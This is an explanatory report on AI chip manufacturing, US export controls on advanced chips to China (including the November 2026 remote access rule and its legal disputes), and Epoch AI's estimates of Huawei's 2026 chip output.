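# Chinese Chip Supply and US-China Decoupling or Cooperation over AI Hardware

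## What is an AI chip, and who controls each step of making one?

An AI chip is a processor for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the best-known example, and Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese line. American firms design most of the world's AI chips. Nvidia alone accounts for about two-thirds of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it and several allies also restrict sales of the machines used to make them. China, the only other country with an AI industry near the American scale, is building its own supply.

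The dispute could move towards decoupling, in which the two countries design, make and use AI hardware without depending on each other. It could also move towards cooperation, in which American chips keep flowing to China within agreed limits, Chinese materials and parts keep flowing to the US, and each government accepts some checks on itself. At present there is some of both. The Business Times' *China earns US$500 million per hour from exports supercharged by AI* put the US share of China's exports in spring 2026 at about 9%, half its peak of 2017–18. Yet AI spending was lifting both economies. Economists at Standard Chartered found that China became the largest supplier of AI-related goods in 2025, though it remained a net importer of advanced chips.

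### The parts of a chip

The word "chip" can mean a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package that goes into a server. A finished AI chip package contains many dies.

The logic die does the arithmetic. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it has, how fast they run, and how well the rest of the package supplies them with data. A maker who wants more units can pack the transistors more densely, make the die larger, or put several dies side by side. Die size reaches its limit first, at about 850 square millimetres, so Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which came a generation after the H100, join two large dies in one package.

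High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the logic and consists of ordinary memory dies in a stack, joined by copper connections that run vertically through the silicon. It is the most expensive component of an AI chip. Logic and memory both rest on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. Thousands of very short wires carry data between them, far more than a conventional circuit board has room for. Assembling these parts is called advanced packaging, and one bad joint can ruin a package full of good dies.

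The part of an AI chip that matters most depends on the task. Training means adjusting a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training the largest models takes tens of thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Their arithmetic units sit idle while they wait for those results, so fast arithmetic and fast links between chips matter most for training.

Running a trained model, called inference, has two stages. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt, which is mostly arithmetic. During decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token it must reread the weights from memory, along with stored results from the conversation so far. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and logic, therefore limits the speed of decode. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read about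 3,300 gigabytes a second. If a model filled that memory and needed all its weights for every token, one user would get at most about 41 tokens a second, however fast the logic die was. Operators serve many users with each reading of the weights, which raises total output but doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

Memory bandwidth is also hard to add because data enters a logic die through its edges. Doubling a die's length and width quadruples the area for arithmetic but only doubles the edge space for memory connections. Huawei's engineers therefore argue for placing memory directly on top of the logic.

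### From design to finished package

The first step in making an AI chip is designing it. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in the United States and Huawei in China design their own AI chips, but most of them own no factory that could make one. According to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*, a cutting-edge design takes a year or longer. The fabrication plant, or fab, gives the designer data about one of its processes, and the design has to fit that process. A designer that loses its fab therefore cannot have another fab make the chip from the same files. Huawei faced this problem when US controls restricted its access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, and it turned to SMIC, China's leading contract manufacturer.

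The fab starts with a polished silicon disc 300 millimetres across, called a wafer. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical and shine ultraviolet light on it through a patterned mask. They wash away part of the coating and etch the exposed material underneath. The fab repeats this with fresh layers and patterns over hundreds of steps, until the wafer carries trillions of transistors and the metal wiring that connects them. A separate facility then usually cuts the wafer into dies, tests them, and packages the good ones.

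How much useful silicon a fab produces depends partly on how finely it can print, which depends on its lithography machines, the tools that project the pattern. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print the finest features, but only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells them, and it cannot sell them to China. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer lines, which slows production and raises the cost. According to figures used in Epoch AI's study of Huawei's roadmap, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

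The other is yield, the share of dies that work. Defects are spread over a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies intact. This is probably why Huawei went from two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to two of about 400 in this year's Ascend 950. At that illustrative defect density, the change would raise the share of working dies from about 18% to 35%.

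SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ship it to TSMC, which joins it to the logic chips. In late 2025, HBM was perhaps the tightest limit on how many AI chips the world could make. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, began to expand HBM production in earnest only this year, and Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

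| Step | Leading firms | Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon (US) | Huawei, Cambricon, Alibaba, Baidu, Biren |
| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | State-backed efforts; no EUV on sale |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan) | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT, XMC |
| Packaging | TSMC (Taiwan) | JCET, Tongfu, Huatian |
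| Software | Nvidia's CUDA (US) | Huawei's CANN |

China has firms at almost every step. It is strong in packaging because foreign chip companies sent that work to Chinese contractors for decades. It is weakest in lithography, though Semafor's *China demonstrates ability to overcome AI compute shortage* mentions a July 2026 report that a state-backed company was starting to mass-produce lithography machines. The United States leads in design and software, but the best fabs are in Taiwan, the EUV machines come from the Netherlands and most HBM comes from South Korea, so Washington can block China's access to the whole chain only if those countries agree or yield to American pressure.

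AI chips also depend on software. Programmers use Nvidia's chips through CUDA, a set of tools that Nvidia has refined for more than fifteen years and that the common machine-learning frameworks support. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, arrived more than a decade after CUDA, and developers complain of bugs, crashes and thin documentation. When the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Huawei has since published much of CANN's code and given the Ascend 950 hardware support for the programming style that CUDA uses, which should make it easier to move code from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

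### How to count chips of different strengths

A million of one chip may do less work than a hundred thousand of another, so regulators and researchers convert them to a common measure. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP). The formula, as it stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is

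TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps (A × B + C) that the chip can perform each second, in trillions. The 2 is there because datasheets by convention count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers involved, and shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to handle.

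*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That figure already includes the factor of 2 in the TPP formula, so the chip's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which people usually round to 16,000. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 manages 1,979 trillion operations a second, and 1,979 × 8 gives about the same total. TPP includes bit length because otherwise a chip's performance would seem to double whenever its user halved the precision. On some newer chips, the totals match less closely. Nvidia's B300 has a TPP of 40,000 based on its 16-bit speed and 54,000 based on its 4-bit speed.

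H100-equivalents (H100e) apply the same idea to whole stocks of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates them by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e. Huawei's Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so each one counts as about half an H100.

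TPP and H100e are both calculated from a chip's specifications, and they can miss large differences in memory bandwidth. Huawei sells the Ascend 950 in two versions that have the same logic dies, and therefore the same TPP and H100e. The 950PR reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes a second and suits prefill, while the 950DT reads at 4 terabytes a second and suits decode. Nvidia's B300 is almost seven times faster than the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice the memory bandwidth. For a company that mostly generates text, comparing the two chips by TPP or H100e therefore makes the 950DT look worse than it is.

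Software can widen the gap between Chinese and Nvidia chips. On paper, the Ascend 910C has 76% of the H100's 16-bit speed, but DeepSeek measured about 60% in its own tests. The choice of program also affects speed on identical hardware. The research firm SemiAnalysis measured one Nvidia rack at 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another.

TPP and H100e don't measure networking. Nvidia's Blackwell racks connect 72 chips so that each can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others, but between racks the rate falls to about 100. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 chips across 16 racks at around 400 gigabytes a second each, and tries to compensate for weaker chips by using more of them. Epoch AI considers such large systems the area where Huawei competes best, but finds too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that they fully make up for the weaker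 chips.

These omissions are large enough to change a trend. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a new index that includes memory and communication between chips showed the world's capacity for running AI agents growing 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times. Still, most estimates of national computing power use H100e, and these corrections are too small to close a gap of ten or twenty times in that unit.

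### Where the compute is

Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese share includes chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI bases these figures on customs records and estimates of domestic production.

The gap has been widening. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's data, puts the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips but less than 10% of the computing power, so its average chip had a little over half the computing power of the world average. Recent years account for much of the cumulative totals because the computing capacity of the chips sold each quarter has been doubling about every nine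 months.

Chinese companies also rent time on chips in foreign data centres, mainly in Southeast Asia, and customs records place those chips in the country that hosts them. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that such rentals made up about a fifth of China's AI compute. If the other four-fifths is the compute inside China, which is a tenth of the world total, then Chinese firms have access to roughly 12% or 13% of the world's AI compute. This estimate is rough because it combines two models with different methods. It leaves the American lead at more than five to one.

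## What do US export controls forbid, and how did they take this form?

US law forbids anyone to send certain goods to certain places, buyers or uses without a licence. This is not an outright ban on selling AI chips to China, because the US government decides which licences to grant. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since 2022 it has extended the rules from AI chips to the memory inside the chips, the foreign factories that make them and, in November 2026, the data centres that rent out time on them.

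### When an exporter needs a licence

An exporter first looks up the item on BIS's Commerce Control List, which describes controlled goods by their technical features and gives each kind a number. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, and the computers and servers that contain them are 4A090. The main test for a chip is its TPP. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls under the strictest heading, 3A090.a, and the H100 has more than three times that. Chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 also fall under it if their performance per square millimetre is high enough.

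Whether a chip needs an export licence also depends on its destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and AI chips face the tightest rules in Country Group D:5, the 22 countries under a US arms embargo. *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), a guide by the law firm Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba among them. Hong Kong counts as part of China, and BIS treats Macau like a D:5 country for AI chips. Exporting an H100 to Shanghai therefore requires a licence, while exporting one to Berlin does not, unless the buyer is a Chinese company's subsidiary.

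An export can also need a licence because of who is buying it or how it will be used. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and institutions that it considers a risk to national security or foreign policy, and suppliers usually need a licence to send them even ordinary goods that others in the same country can buy without one. Exports for some uses, such as making advanced chips in China, need a licence whoever the buyer is. Liability often depends on whether the exporter had "knowledge" of the buyer or use, which the EAR defines to include awareness of a high probability, so an exporter cannot protect itself by declining to ask.

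The EAR also cover many goods made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made chip falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the plant that made it depends on equipment that is such a product. Nearly every advanced fab uses American machines, so TSMC needs a US licence to send an advanced AI chip from Taiwan to China, even when a Chinese firm designed it. The chip stays under the EAR after a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server.

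An exporter that needs a licence may still be able to get one. For each control, BIS publishes the standard officials use to review applications. Under a presumption of denial, they start from refusal and the applicant has to overcome it, while under case-by-case review they weigh each application without that starting point. BIS can therefore loosen a control considerably while keeping the licence requirement. A rule of 15 January in the Federal Register (2026) did this for chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, an H100 with better memory, by moving them from presumption of denial to case-by-case review for China. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume of that product sold for use in the United States.

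### The national security case

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justifies the controls by what a rival's military and intelligence services could do with the chips. In a press release, BIS said the 2022 and 2023 rules aimed to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". In its January 2025 rule on chip factories, BIS cited weapons development and military decision-making. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), gives a longer list, including weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, the theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation".

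None of these uses needs a special military chip. The processors that train a shopping assistant can also train a model that searches for software flaws, and an export officer cannot tell from a purchase order which use the buyer intends. BIS therefore controls how much computing power reaches Chinese companies in general, and most of the affected firms are commercial. Critics can fairly object that the controls are much broader than the threat BIS describes. The January 2026 change is also hard to reconcile with this reasoning, because the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, which BIS had kept from China since 2022 on security grounds.

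### How each rule led to the next

The chip controls began with Huawei, which BIS put on the Entity List in May 2019 after US prosecutors charged it with evading sanctions on Iran. American suppliers then needed licences to sell to Huawei, but TSMC could still make chips that Huawei designed, because the EAR mostly did not cover chips made in Taiwan. In 2020 BIS widened the foreign direct product rule for Huawei, and TSMC stopped supplying the company that September. Chinese companies not on the Entity List could still buy the world's best AI chips.

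In October 2022 BIS began to control the chips by their performance, and the same rule restricted chipmaking machines. Buyers in China now needed a licence for any chip that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Because only chips that met both thresholds needed a licence, Nvidia could legally sell Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which were nearly the same as its best chips and computed as fast, but had slower links between chips.

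In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the link-speed test with one of performance density, which is TPP divided by die area. The change was meant to stop designers from avoiding the control by splitting a powerful chip into several small ones. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023) notes that the China-wide licence requirement stayed in force alongside the new parameters. BIS also extended the requirement to dozens of other countries from which it feared chips would be diverted to prohibited buyers. From 17 November 2023, advanced chips needed a licence, whatever their destination, if they were "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, and three years later lawyers are arguing over what "for" means.

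Finished chips were now controlled, but China could still buy the parts to make its own, above all high-bandwidth memory. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added that memory to the control list. Most of it comes from South Korea, so a ban on American exports alone would have achieved little. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS added eight entries to the list for memory, chipmaking machines and related technology, and extended its jurisdiction over goods made abroad.

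Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes several more rules from the last weeks of the Biden administration. One addressed foreign fabs, after investigators found TSMC-made dies in Huawei's Ascend chips in 2024 even though TSMC had not knowingly supplied Huawei for four years. It required fabs and packaging companies to presume that any advanced logic chip falls under 3A090.a. They could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer or recognised it as authorised, or if a trusted company packaged the chip and confirmed that it had too few transistors to be a powerful AI processor.

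The other rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (the AI Diffusion Rule), was far more ambitious. Published on 15 January 2025, it would have required a licence to export advanced chips almost anywhere. Close allies would have received generous exemptions, most other countries would have faced limits on quantity, and D:5 countries would have stayed shut out. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It was meant to stop chips and computing power from reaching China through third countries, but it would also have limited supplies to countries that had no part in that trade. Chip companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025, before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that BIS would not enforce it.

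For the most powerful chips, the Diffusion Rule had folded the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad into a new worldwide requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters wondered whether a Chinese company's subsidiary in, say, Malaysia could now buy those chips without a licence. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, clarified that it could not, because the older requirement had never lapsed. The guidance let "bona fide operators" of existing data centres keep using and servicing their chips until further notice.

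The controls limited who could own the chips, but a Chinese company could still rent time on chips owned by a Malaysian or Singaporean company. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as sales to China fell.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

BIS released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies immediately, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the rule came amid worldwide attention to the diversion of chips to China and predictions of intense oversight by Congress. BIS's announcement (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction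 of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. That is unusual wording for an agency presenting its own regulation, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reads it as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

The central provision is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" (the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned). "Chinese companies" is shorthand for any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau.

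The threshold is easy to convert into chips. Rounding the H100's TPP to 16,000 gives

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips.

For Nvidia's newer B300, at the higher of its two TPP figures, the one that counts under the rules, the answer is 12,000,000 ÷ 54,000, or about 222. A data centre crosses the line only when it goes above 12 million, and the National Law Review did not round the H100's TPP, so its numbers come out a little differently:

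| Hardware | TPP of each unit | Units needed to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the industry had attacked as too strict, would have let a customer in most countries buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. The new limit is less than half that figure, though the old one counted purchases and the new one counts access by Chinese companies.

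This threshold is also far below what a company needs to train a leading model. Even at their theoretical top speed, which no real system reaches, 758 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the level at which the Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. A cluster that size is useful for adapting an existing model or running one for customers. BIS writes that it wants to prevent the "training or running" of advanced models, and a threshold this low makes sense only if BIS cares about running them as well as training them.

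An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and workloads over a network as a single whole. A digital link is enough for data centers to count as linked, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the chips that serve Chinese customers from the rest. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected operators. Without fast links between them, those chips would be no help with a large training run, but they could be used to answer users' questions.

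#### Checking the customer's customers

Chip sellers usually don't know who rents time from the data centres they supply, but BIS now expects them to find out. A seller has to obtain information on how the data centre checks its own customers, including whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls them. BIS says this is meant to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If the data centre can't or won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping.

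According to Holland & Knight, the requirement also applies when the data centre's customer is, for example, an Indonesian company that trains models for a Chinese one or supplies models to it. The seller therefore needs to know who the customer is and have some idea of what it does with the chips and for whom. A server maker can probably learn this only by asking and trusting the answer.

The licence requirement can also apply after the chips are sold. If a data centre with no Chinese customers later takes some on and crosses the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers who ship without a licence must warn their customers of this requirement.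 WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centres that American companies operate.

The EAR govern exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and a chip in a US data centre has gone through none of these. As the National Law Review points out, the new section therefore does not, by its terms, stop a Chinese company from renting American chips inside the United States. That is an odd result for a rule about remote access, but the gap may have worried BIS less because the US government has other ways to monitor or pressure data-centre operators at home.

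#### Existing operators and recommender systems

Data centres that already rented large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Officials will review applications case by case, which on paper is a gentler standard than the presumption of denial for Chinese companies trying to buy Nvidia's newest chips outright, so BIS could approve some rentals. The penalty for missing the deadline is vague. Operators without a licence "face future export restrictions", and WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift. The threat is strongest for operators that need to keep buying new American chips, as most do.

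BIS made one exemption, for "commercial recommender systems" like those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what each user sees. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest products, services or content, and the exporter has to file a report with BIS. WilmerHale notes that the definition excludes any system that generates new content. BIS plausibly argues that recommenders don't pose the same threat to national security, but the exemption depends on what the customer does with the chips, and nothing in the hardware prevents another use. A company that also trained a chatbot on the chips would break the terms, and BIS would have to rely on the company's records to discover it.

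#### Other routes to foreign chips

The rest of the rule targets two other ways for Chinese companies to get computing power. To limit diversion, BIS now requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but companies with American parents are exempt.

It has also narrowed the options for fabs that make chips for foreign designers. Under the January 2025 rule, a Chinese designer without BIS approval could still have an advanced chip made abroad if a trusted packager confirmed that its transistor count was low enough. Designers based in China and several other groups of countries, or with parent companies there, have lost that route and generally need BIS to approve or recognise them first. This will also affect some companies with no connection to China. Holland & Knight warns that Israeli chip designers can't qualify as authorised and face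 immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them.

BIS has formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule. This removed the country tiers, the control on model weights, and several special licences and exemptions, according to a clause-by-clause summary in the National Law Review (2026). The version of the foreign direct product rule that covers AI chips stays in force worldwide. The rescission at least ends an eighteen-month period in which companies worked with a rule that was still on the books but that BIS had promised not to enforce.

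### Was renting already illegal?

In the preamble to the new rule, BIS claims that much of the rental business had been breaking the law for three years. It says the 2023 requirement for chips "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent "is not, and has never been" limited to chips delivered to such a company. In its view, the requirement also covers chips that go to someone else on the company's behalf, for example when the Chinese company is the real purchaser, or when it is the main remote user with more than 50% of a data centre's compute. BIS advises companies that violated the requirement to report themselves.

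This older control has no minimum size. A data centre with 300 H100s is well under the 12 million threshold, but on BIS's reading, its supplier would have needed a licence if it knew in advance that a Chinese company would use 200 of them. The time limit for penalties is normally five years, so any shipment since November 2023 that broke this rule could still be penalised.

Most of the law firms writing about the rule are sceptical of BIS's claims about past deployments, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable". BIS told companies in a 2009 advisory opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships no goods, software or technology to the user. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that US controls did not bar such rentals before November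 2026. In its 2023 rule, BIS described Chinese use of rented computing as a concern for which it was still considering a regulatory response, so companies reading it would reasonably have thought that no response was yet in force.

BIS can argue that the old opinions covered the service of renting, while the 2023 requirement covers shipping the chip. On this reading, a data centre may rent to a Chinese customer freely, but a supplier may still need a licence to send it chips that everyone involved knows are for that customer. This fits the word "for" well when a Malaysian company builds a data centre for a single Chinese tenant who signed up before the chips arrived. It fits much less well when an ordinary cloud company buys chips for general use and later finds that Chinese customers have taken 51% of them. The National Law Review also presents the 50% threshold as BIS's current interpretation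 of the older control, but companies could not have followed that threshold before they learned of it.

BIS may also lack the authority to regulate remote access at all. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would extend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to remote access through cloud services. BIS would probably not have needed the bill if it already had this power. BIS can respond that the new section still regulates physical chips, through their export or change of use. That argument is strong for new shipments but weaker for data centres that installed their chips years ago and have kept the same customers, and these are the operators who face the 90-day deadline. A court challenge would be difficult in any case, because the 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the statute under which courts usually review agency actions.

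### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle the question of authority. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). The Senate has not passed it, and WilmerHale wrote on 18 November that the bill had some support in both parties but was still not law. If enacted, it would put future controls on remote access on firm legal ground. It would do little to support BIS's claim about the past, and companies accused over old rentals would probably cite it as proof that the law had needed changing.

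The AI OVERWATCH Act responds to the opposite worry, that the executive branch will license too many exports. It would give Congress time to review and a chance to block licences for advanced AI chips going to China and other adversaries, much as it can with large arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026, shortly after BIS opened the way to H200 sales, but it has not become law.

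Both bills will lapse unless they pass both chambers before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If they lapse, the members elected in November would have to introduce them again. Meanwhile, BIS can change the review standard, the 12 million threshold or the list of countries by issuing another rule, as it has done repeatedly since 2022, both to tighten and to loosen the controls.

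## How many AI chips can China make itself?

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips, and Epoch AI's median estimate is that it will produce about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, and its average chip is more than six times as powerful. In H100-equivalents, that is 880,000 for Huawei, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch AI kept that share for 2026 when it updated the study on 24 September 2026, and it estimates about 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

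Huawei publishes launch dates and specifications for its chips but says little about how many it makes. Outsiders therefore count the parts.

### From wafers to finished chips

An AI chip needs both logic dies and memory, so whichever is scarcer limits production. The logic supply is easier to check. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 square millimetres, the size Huawei uses in the Ascend 950. Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that 26% of SMIC's 7-nanometre dies work, against 90% at TSMC. At SMIC's rate, a wafer gives about 36 good dies, enough for 18 chips with two dies each. Making 1.5 million chips a year would take about 83,000 wafers, or 7,000 a month.

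SMIC can process far more than that. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts its capacity for advanced processes at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and calls the figure conservative. The older Ascend 910C's bigger dies, packaging failures and phone processors made on the same machines all use up some of this capacity, but plenty remains.

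Memory is in much shorter supply. A 910C carries 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of these chips. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million if it had enough memory.

Estimates of China's HBM output also depend on timing. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that CXMT devoted about 5,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2025 and would reach about 30,000 by the end of 2026. Epoch AI builds on these figures but treats 30,000 as the rate in December, when the ramp-up ends, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. A wafer that CXMT starts in August therefore counts towards 2027. Together, these two assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by three-quarters.

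The behaviour of the Chinese government and Huawei also suggests that memory limits China's AI chip production. Patel and colleagues report that in the 2025 trade talks China asked the US to relax its export controls on high-bandwidth memory, but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC. Huawei recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60% and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

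### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

Epoch AI's total is the sum of four estimates, one for each source of memory. In the last column of the table, an Ascend 950 counts as about half an H100 and a 910C as about three-quarters. The column's total matches Epoch AI's 880,000 except for rounding.

| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
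| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

The largest number depends on a press report that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of the 950PR this year. Epoch AI examined a picture that appears to show the chip and found the memory modules too far from the logic to be HBM. They look more like LPDDR, the cheaper memory used in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. But Huawei describes the memory as its own version of HBM, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) lists a Huawei card built on the 950PR with 112 gigabytes of HBM. The memory bandwidth is half that of the 910C, which fits Epoch AI's reading better. If the memory were HBM, China would be making several times as much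 HBM as SemiAnalysis believes.

The 430,000 Ascend 910Cs come from a stockpile that Chinese companies built up just before the US controls on HBM took effect. BIS announced those controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks to China in that gap, and Chinese buyers ended up with about 13 million in all. Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei:

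13 million stacks × 80% × 16 gigabytes = 166 million gigabytes.

By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs, with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and 610,000 Ascend 910Cs. If one package in five failed, production used 122 million gigabytes. The 44 million or so left in the stockpile would be enough, after the same losses, for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 to that number because it thinks smuggled memory went into that many of the 2025 chips, leaving more of the stockpile for this year.

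The result is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the remainder would be enough for about 150,000 chips, not 280,000. The estimate of newly smuggled memory is even weaker. Epoch AI derives it from unusually high revenue at two distributors suspected of selling HBM to China, assumes a price of $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative.

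Foreign memory therefore goes into about 510,000 of this year's chips, which have roughly two-fifths of the computing power. The other 990,000 probably use Chinese memory and provide about 500,000 H100e, around 2% of Nvidia's output. This is the better estimate of what China can make by itself, although SMIC's factories also depend on foreign machines. Epoch AI expects the stockpile, which supplies Huawei's second-largest group of chips, to run out this year.

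### Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone

Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could make if CXMT and the smaller XMC were its only sources of memory, leaving out the 950PR as well as all foreign HBM. It compares how much usable HBM each company has, after manufacturing losses, and how much computing power each builds around a gigabyte of it. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage shrinks to 11 times, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte grows to 9 times:

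2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 99

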